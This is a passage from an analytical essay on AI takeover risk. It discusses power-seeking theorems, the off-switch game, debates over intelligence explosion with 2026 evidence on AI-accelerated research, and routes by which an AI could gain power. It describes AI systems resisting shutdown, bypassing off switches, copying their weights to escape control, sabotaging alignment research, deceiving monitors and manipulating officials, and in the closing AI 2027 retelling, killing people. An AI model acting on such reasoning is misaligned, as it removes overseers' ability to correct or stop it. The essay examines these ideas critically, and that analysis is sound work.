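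"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals, measured by how well it could do on average across those goals. For example, an agent might have to choose between shutting down and staying on, which would let it pick the best of three other outcomes. If the value of each outcome, including shutdown, is independently and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, shutdown is worth 50 on average, while the best of the other three is worth 75. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power and is usually the better choice. The paper also applies the result to the video game *Pac-Man*. When one direction leads straight into a ghost and the other leaves thousands of possible endings open, most scoring rules favour staying alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real one.

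The proof depends on several assumptions:

- **The agent is optimal.** It always finds the best possible course of action, which no trained system does in a complicated environment.
- **The environment is simple.** It has a finite number of states, and the agent can see exactly which one it is in.
- **The agent is patient.** The result about shutdown is for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares mainly about the next few minutes may have no reason to avoid being switched off tonight.
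- **Shutdown is a single outcome.** If the agent in the small case could choose among three ways of being shut down, each with its own value, there would be three outcomes on each side and the tendency would disappear.

The theorem is also far removed from any real system, because "most goals" means most of the possible rearrangements, all counted equally, and developers don't pick a goal at random. Those who reward an agent for accepting shutdown are deliberately aiming for one of the six arrangements, out of 24, in which shutdown is best. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

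Training could also produce goals for which staying on is useful more often than a random draw would. A company favours such goals when it rewards its agents for finishing long tasks despite every obstacle. Which of these effects is larger depends on the training, and counting possible goals can't show which it is. Turner has since argued against assuming that a trained system pursues reward as its goal. In his view, reward shapes a system's habits during training, much as praise can shape a child's habits without becoming the child's goal in later life.

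The theorem also does not show that an agent would take power away from people. An agent can gain options without reducing anyone else's, as a person does by learning a second language. Turner and colleagues conjecture that an agent often would accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when this happens.

### The off-switch game

Russell's proposed solution is to build machines that are unsure what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, studied this idea with a game played by a human and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, bypassing the off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also propose the plan and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off.

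Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The human knows which. The robot's choices then have these expected values:

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the plan and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. If the human presses the switch, the robot learns that the plan was a mistake and that being stopped was better by its own standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the human chooses perfectly, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. The result depends on the robot treating the human's use of the switch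 as information about the plan. The robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to a random shutdown by lightning, because that would reveal nothing about the plan.

But people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. In the example above, the value of waiting falls from 6 to 5, which still beats acting at once. But if the robot is 95% sure that its plan is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth only 8.5, so the robot has reason to bypass the switch. In this simple version, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely to make a mistake than the plan is to be bad.

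Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. That is sensible for a car, but the same reasoning is awkward when applied to a superintelligence, because compared with it, every adult might have the judgment of a toddler. A system also has less reason to defer to people as it becomes more certain of what they want. The original analysis assumed one particular pattern of human error and beliefs that follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of error, and the robot's choice still depends on both.

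A robot that is confidently wrong about what people want is more dangerous still. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction. Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 that such a system should shut down when someone presses the button, shouldn't press the button itself or prevent anyone from pressing it, and shouldn't build helpers that ignore it. Russell's robot is an example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine learns what people want from what they do. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that such a robot can fail every one of the 2015 tests if its designers make a mistake in the range of human preferences it considers possible. If people's actual preferences lie outside that range, more evidence won't lead the robot to them, and it will override people because it calculates that this is for their good. The shutdown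 button may therefore fail when the designers have made a mistake, which is when it is most useful.

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant about the robot's plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets each player see only part of the situation, and proves that the robot can then have reason to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, an AI that runs a power grid might know that cutting off one district will prevent a national blackout. If the operator can see only the district going dark, and there is no time to explain, the AI would serve the operator better by not waiting for permission. The paper also warns that simple attempts to make the AI defer more can backfire.

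The game also assumes a robot that already aims to do what is best for the human. Giving a real system that aim is a large part of the alignment problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do show, however, that intelligence doesn't inevitably lead a system to resist shutdown, since a very capable system could have good reason to accept it.

### Do machines need a built-in wish for power?

In a passage in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker calls it a fallacy to suppose that intelligence implies a will to power. He argues that humans have both because natural selection, a competitive process, produced them. Engineers design AI, so he sees nothing that would give it a will to power. In a 2022 debate he mocked the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

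The standard reply is that the argument doesn't assume an AI would lust for power. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a discussion of the debate, complained that Pinker had overlooked instrumental convergence, which explains power-seeking without that assumption. Omohundro's chess robot seeks power as a means to its goal, much as a driver stops for petrol to keep going. This explains where the motive would come from, but it doesn't show that a real AI system would plan far enough ahead, or care enough about any one goal, for the motive to matter.

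Pinker has another argument that fits those doubts better. He argues that a machine that pursued paperclips and ignored everything else people want would be artificially stupid, and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and put it in charge. He is probably right that nobody would do so on purpose. The reply is that developers don't choose a system's goals directly, as the coin-collecting agent shows, and that having many goals doesn't remove the problem, because a system that is switched off can't achieve any of them. Still, one of those goals might be to respect people's decisions, and it would outweigh the rest if it were strong enough.

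Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in a 2019 article, "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and social animals a drive to dominate, and that an AI would have such drives only if someone built them in. In an online discussion that followed, Russell replied with the example of the coffee robot, which resists being switched off although its designers gave it no survival instinct. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without adding terms to keep it safe.

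Omohundro said that the drives appear unless designers counteract them, and LeCun answers that designers will. So the two sides mainly disagree about how hard this is. LeCun imagines engineers writing safeguards into the objective, while Russell thinks those safeguards would be as difficult to specify as the objective itself. A later section describes tests of whether current models resist shutdown, which provide some evidence.

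### Is the tendency strong enough to matter?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some convergence exists but argues that it supports Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. In "Instrumental Divergence", he imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen basic desires and uses decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to make. He finds that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that protect its present desires, and choices that give it more options later. He finds no separate bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

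A plan can be more likely than its rivals to be the best and still be unlikely to be the best. If an agent has 1,000 possible plans and seizing power is twice as likely as the average plan to be the best, its chance is still only one in 500. The small case gave 75% because it counted every outcome in which the agent stays on, including those in which it does something harmless.

Defenders of Bostrom can reply that money, computing power and influence matter mainly because they widen an agent's later choices, so Gallow's third bias may still favor acquiring resources. The philosopher Christian Tarsney took a middle position in 2025. He thinks the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but often predicts little, because one can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. The claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute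 power. People fear this situation most, but an agent can only be in it if the other claims in the takeover argument are also true.

Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further than Gallow. Both distrust predictions made by pure reasoning, and Arepo opens with Gallow's remark that AI's dangers are "not easily identified from the armchair". Arepo argues that writers have used the term "instrumental convergence" so loosely that it may never have yielded a real prediction, and that categorical predictions made before any evidence is available have usually failed. He wants to replace the idea with something better grounded. The charge of vagueness is fair for much popular writing, but less so for Turner and colleagues, who define "power" and "most" exactly. The problem with their work is that real systems may not meet its conditions.

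### Two notions of intelligence

In their 2021 paper "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality", the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon call the argument invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say the claim that AI will surpass people and escape their control relies on general intelligence, the full range of what human minds can do, including asking whether one's goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find means to a given end. An agent with only instrumental intelligence would never question the value of paperclips, as a generally intelligent one might, but Müller and Cannon see no reason to expect it to become superintelligent in the general sense. They accept that such an agent could still cause great damage if people designed or used it badly.

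Bostrom's defenders can answer that instrumental intelligence is enough to gain control if it is broad. A system would need to be good at science, strategy, computer security and persuasion, all of which are matters of finding means to ends. It wouldn't need to ask whether its goal was worthwhile. They can also deny that reflection would change the goal. A system could understand every argument against making paperclips and still not be moved to stop. If it judged a possible change of goal by its present goal, it would have reason to avoid the change.

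This reply refutes the charge that the argument is invalid, but it doesn't show that a broadly capable system would keep its goal through long reflection. People sometimes change their minds about what matters, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would. A change wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, because a system that started with decent goals might abandon them.

### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

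In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a debate after being annoyed by his posts on social media. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that formal debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He praised Alexander warmly but maintained that most scenarios of AI doom, starting with the paperclip machine, are "preposterous".

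In the first of his four arguments, he accused believers in doom of treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent", in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expected GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, and models to pass people at some point. He also reviewed Pinker's past doubts. In 2022, Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as not being able to add one trophy to two. In 2023, he pointed out that a model couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning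 and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that progress would be exponential. Later models answered such questions easily, and by the time Alexander wrote, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander also argued that intelligence behaves much like a single quantity. Studies find that rats and primates that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Likewise, across generations of AI models, the best translators are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in either.

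Alexander is more convincing in this part of the exchange, because Pinker's doubts about progress have become less plausible over time. Pinker is still right about experiments, since even a brilliant system can't deduce the result of a drug trial that nobody has run. But this limits how fast a system could learn and act, not what goals it would have. Alexander's examples don't show what those goals would be either, because a model can get better at everything without acquiring a goal that conflicts with people's.

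Pinker's November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with one of the endings of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence cures most diseases, ends poverty and appears to be safely aligned. It spreads factories and solar panels around the remaining people until they get in its way, then kills them with biological weapons. Pinker presents this as an example of how far-fetched such forecasts are. In *AI 2027*, the ending is meant to illustrate instrumental convergence, with the system killing people because it wants the land and not because it has anything against them.

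Robbins (2026) satirizes the debate between Alexander and Pinker in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, written in the novelist's voice. According to Robbins, both men agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and disagree only about the nature of the machine. In this account, Alexander holds that a machine can have goals beyond those its builders intended. Pinker thinks AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity protects against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power this gives them.

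Instrumental convergence works in people's favor while a system depends on them. A system with reason to preserve itself also has reason to keep alive the people who supply it, until machines can do their work. In *AI 2027*, the AI starts killing people only after the factories and solar panels are in place.

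## Could machine intelligence pull far ahead of ours quickly?

Machine intelligence could quickly pull far ahead of ours if each improvement in AI sped up the search for the next one enough to outweigh the search getting harder. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. A takeover doesn't require one, since AI could also surpass people gradually, but a fast rise would leave people little time to notice and correct a mistake in a system's goals.

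### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

In 1965, Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could design better machines than people can, and he concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

This argument has a gap, because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers filled the gap in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). If people built the first such machine, it is something people can design. Because it is a better designer than people, it could build something more intelligent than the best machine people can build, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to every machine after that.

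But each improvement might be smaller than the last. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, the next adds 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would be more intelligent than the one before, but even an endless series would never get more than about 21% above the starting point. Chalmers therefore added the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought this plausible because small differences in design ability matter so much among people. Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important.

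Chalmers also assumed that developers would reach human-level AI by a method they could extend, such as better algorithms on bigger computers, and that no war, shortage of resources or deliberate decision would stop the process. He allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each stage after it, so someone could accept his argument without expecting machines to pull ahead quickly.

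### When feedback accelerates and when it fades

Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to design its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the last:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

All the generations fit within 24 months, however many there are, and the tenth finishes with less than a day left. In reality, some physical limit would stop the series, but ten generations might be enough for machine intelligence to pull far ahead of ours.

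The halving assumes that each generation works twice as fast as the last on a problem that is no harder. If each step is also twice as hard, the two effects cancel out, every generation takes 12 months and nothing explodes. In general, if each generation multiplies the speed of research by s and each step multiplies the difficulty by d, then:

length of generation n = 12 months × (d / s)ⁿ⁻¹

Progress accelerates if s is larger than d, holds steady if they are equal, and slows down if d is larger. With s fixed at 2, the results are:

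| Each step is harder by a factor of | Fifth generation takes | All generations together take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no harder) | 0.75 months | 24 months |
| 1.5 | 3.8 months | 48 months |
| 2 | 12 months | No limit, at a steady pace |
| 3 | 61 months | No limit, at an ever slower pace |

Economists describe the same condition in terms of returns to research effort. In a scenario where AI does all the research using a fixed stock of computer chips, growth accelerates if doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. Growth holds steady if efficiency exactly doubles, and slows if it less than doubles.

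Machines could still pull far ahead of people through steady growth, without an intelligence explosion. If a new generation arrives every 12 months and is twice as capable as the last, the tenth successor is 1,024 times as capable as the original, though people would have about ten years to observe the change.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

According to the research *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic reported that by the second quarter of 2026 its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as they had before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued from this that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

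Research output can grow more slowly than the amount of code. If half of a researcher's work is choosing ideas and interpreting results, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work, then output could at most double even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise in code means either that code can partly replace the other work or that much of the extra code is worth little. One reader replied to Kwa that developers may be testing more product ideas and finding good ones about as often as before.

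In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a second report two months later, OpenAI estimated how often agents finish tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on agents, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents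 ace 79% of training-run checks*, but OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

Neither kind of figure shows how much faster AI itself is improving. To find out, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain this, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

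METR's estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Outsiders can therefore examine the evidence that progress sped up but have to trust METR about the cause.

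Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If only the software side speeds up, it has to go roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power isn't growing any faster, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
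3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is consistent with Cotra's estimate. If Cotra is right, AI is already an extremely powerful research aid, but ten times as much labour produces only twice as much progress. For progress to keep accelerating, AI's contribution to labour would have to grow much faster than progress does.

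*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that staff at the research institute Epoch AI do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the same standards as human work. In October the best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six recent models met the staff standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

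Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't build it, so these tasks leave out much of the engineering that AI developers do. Still, the weaknesses it found are in judgement, and METR's assessment is consistent with that. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so the feedback loop still depends on people in 2026. Anthropic's researchers did, however, see "signs of life" in AI's ability to make such contributions.

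### The jump in pretraining

Another sign of acceleration is a sharp fall in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record back to GPT-3.5 and proposes that developers use the measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

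*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the loss of 13 of these models on a sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

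The jump could have a more ordinary explanation than AI doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. The data fit this quite well, since the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its sample of text was small.

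Models improved greatly during those flat years, so loss fails to capture much of their progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out the same limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's own loss curve.

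The capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, to explain the difference, METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, but this is only a hypothesis.

An earlier acceleration is also a reason for caution. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability sped up when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts at programming problems and no outside tools, didn't speed up. Human researchers had found a better way to train models, and progress accelerated mainly on the kinds of task they trained them for.

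### Forecasts

AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR published its assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would still fall short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires beating humans by a wide margin.

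Their methods give a range of dates:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff members' own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

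The agreement counts for less because Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as their single biggest source, and most of these methods extend trends at the same company. They calculate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of reaching that speedup by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. This surprise could mean that AI is improving faster than they thought, or that METR's estimate is too high.

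The group has also moved its dates in both directions. *AI 2027* depicted AI advancing from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates little, but the November revision brought them forward sharply.

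Other forecasts have predicted slower progress. A simple model that Kwa published in February put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. These forecasts rest on far more measurement than Good's guess about the twentieth century did, but they are still imprecise, since one redacted assessment can move a date by a year or more.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that it is extraordinary to claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses ours, and that defenders of this claim haven't offered strong enough evidence. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person suggests that design ability brings large returns at one point on the scale. An intelligence explosion requires those returns to stay large over many generations of machines, and Thorstad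 gives several reasons to expect that they won't.

One reason to doubt that machine intelligence could pull far ahead quickly is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The number of researchers grew, so the doublings continued, but each researcher achieved much less.

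The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, so an 18-fold rise means each doubling was only about 15% harder than the last. If every doubling had also doubled the speed of research, d would have been 1.15 and s would have been 2, and all the generations together would have taken no more than about 28 months. Denser chips didn't speed up research that much, because people did the thinking. Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out an explosion unless they outweigh the growth in research capacity. METR's assessment weakens this objection further, since progress at Anthropic appears to have doubled in pace even though ideas were getting harder to find.

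Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale. Every 400 rating points multiply a chess player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gained 400 points every decade would improve linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. The evidence for acceleration is ambiguous in the same way. A model that gains index points twice as fast isn't necessarily becoming intelligent twice as fast, and nobody has a scale that could show whether it is.

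His argument about bottlenecks has held up better. Suppose a 12-month generation consists of six months of thinking and six months of experiments and training. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the generation would still take six months, so progress could at most double in speed. Cotra assumes a softer limit, in which extra thinking can partly make up for scarce computing power because researchers choose better experiments and run smaller ones. A doubling is compatible with either view. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, takes this to cover the next year.

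Training time alone would disrupt the series of halvings. Outside estimates that gw cites put the largest training runs at three to four months. In the example, developers would have only six weeks for the fourth generation, so they would need a much shorter run or a way to improve the model without one. They might achieve this through more efficient training or through reinforcement learning on an existing model, but they would have to keep doing so as the deadlines shrank.

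Data could be another constraint. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of data and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. AI can contribute to better designs, and also to better data by filtering text and writing practice problems. But it can't produce the results of an experiment that nobody has run, which is the limit Pinker pointed out.

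Chips and energy also limit the loop, because chip factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build. AI couldn't double its hardware every few months, however clever it became. A loop confined to software could still begin in existing data centres, and slow adoption elsewhere in the economy wouldn't delay it, because developers use their own models first. METR found that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, which suggests that software can speed up progress by itself. The finding doesn't show how far software could do so before hardware became the limit.

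The year's evidence has done the least to meet Thorstad's demand for proof that acceleration would last. Adding AI to a team of human researchers could produce a single large gain that then levels off, and in its first year this would look much like the start of an intelligence explosion. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to see whether models built with AI's help speed up the next round of development by even more.

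## How could superior intelligence turn into power over human affairs?

An AI system could gain power by breaking into computers, persuading or paying people, controlling weapons or infrastructure, or becoming so useful that institutions couldn't manage without it. The third claim in the four-step argument for takeover is that a superintelligence would succeed in gaining power. Intelligence alone isn't enough, however quickly a system acquires it, because even a system that knew exactly how to run a country's power grid would still need someone to give it the controls or a way to take them.

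### The main routes

Computer intrusion requires the least cooperation from people. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them to another machine can run the model there. An AI that copied its own weights to computers its developer didn't know about could keep running after the developer switched off the original. It could also break into other systems to get money, private messages and more computing power. Models have already broken into real organisations' systems during tests, as the next section describes.

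A system without a body can also get people to act for it. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares such a system to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. It could pay, blackmail or trick people, or just ask them. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back, although the model hadn't tried to recruit anyone. Another language model drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist. These cases show that people will act on what an AI tells them when doing so takes little effort or risk, but getting an official to betray a government would be much harder.

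An AI with money would have less need to persuade people. It could earn money by doing remote work and then hire people for physical jobs without telling them who their employer was. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that such a system needn't be exceptionally intelligent. It asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. It argues that anyone who would worry about them should also worry about an equally large number of AI systems that are only as capable as people.

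Weapons could bring power more directly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that expects advanced AI to give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to defeat every rival with little damage to itself. Its members expect AI to produce missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, and vast swarms of drones. But they mostly imagine a government that stays in control of its AI. For the AI to gain the advantage itself, the government would have to let it direct the weapons or fail to stop it from seizing them.

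An institution can also come to depend on AI without any crime or conflict. In the earlier example of a country that lets AI set its interest rates, after twenty years the central bank might have nobody left who had ever set one. The country would still have the legal right to switch the system off, but doing so might cause a financial crisis.

Dependence is one reason people might not be able to shut down a superintelligence. Another is that it could spread to many places before anyone tried. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, summarises a paper from the research institute RAND on how to fight an AI that has escaped control. The options include destroying electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and using other AI systems against it. Clark concludes that these options would cause huge collateral damage and might not work.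 People therefore have a much better chance if they act early, and the two best-known takeover scenarios are meant to show why they might not.

### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each AI system to help build the next. By September 2027, its newest system, Agent-4, does better AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it work at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity.

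Training has mostly rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at difficult tasks. It has also rewarded honesty, but outside a few areas where OpenBrain can check the answers, merely appearing honest earns the same reward. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research and gain influence, and it regards the company's rules much as some chief executives regard red tape.

Researchers catch Agent-4 when they find that adding random noise to it improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage them. Tools that examine its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. But none of this is proof, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, the government joins a committee to oversee the company, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

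Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the committee's trust through ordinary office politics and soon advises most senior officials, who talk to it for hours a day. It could probably attempt a coup, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it waits. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons and that only AI can match them, while DeepCent's AI tells Beijing the same about America. Both governments give AI control of weapons and of special economic zones. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

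The two AI systems have different goals, but neither wants a war. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both countries but actually serves the two AI systems. By 2030 its robot economy has filled the economic zones and much of the ocean, and Consensus-1 kills the people who occupy the remaining land.

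Each step requires something to go right for the AI and wrong for people:

| Step | Right for the AI | Wrong for people |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 acquires its own goals | Further training doesn't remove them | OpenBrain can't check what its training produced |
| Researchers catch it | The evidence stays ambiguous | The committee fears China more than Agent-4 |
| It builds Agent-5 | It solves the alignment problem that defeated its developers | The weaker systems monitoring it can't prove sabotage |
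| Agent-5 becomes an adviser | It never gets caught manipulating anyone important | Officials stop seeking independent advice |
| It gains weapons and factories | Robots can quickly build more robots | Both militaries stop requiring human approval |
| The AI systems make a deal | Each can verify that the other is keeping its side | Inspectors can't tell whom Consensus-1 serves |
| It kills nearly everyone | Machines can run the economy alone | No country has kept effective defences outside its reach |

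Kokotajlo and his co-authors doubt that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into absolutely anything, and say their scenario would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. In the scenario, people give Agent-5 most of its power because it is useful and they are afraid of a rival.

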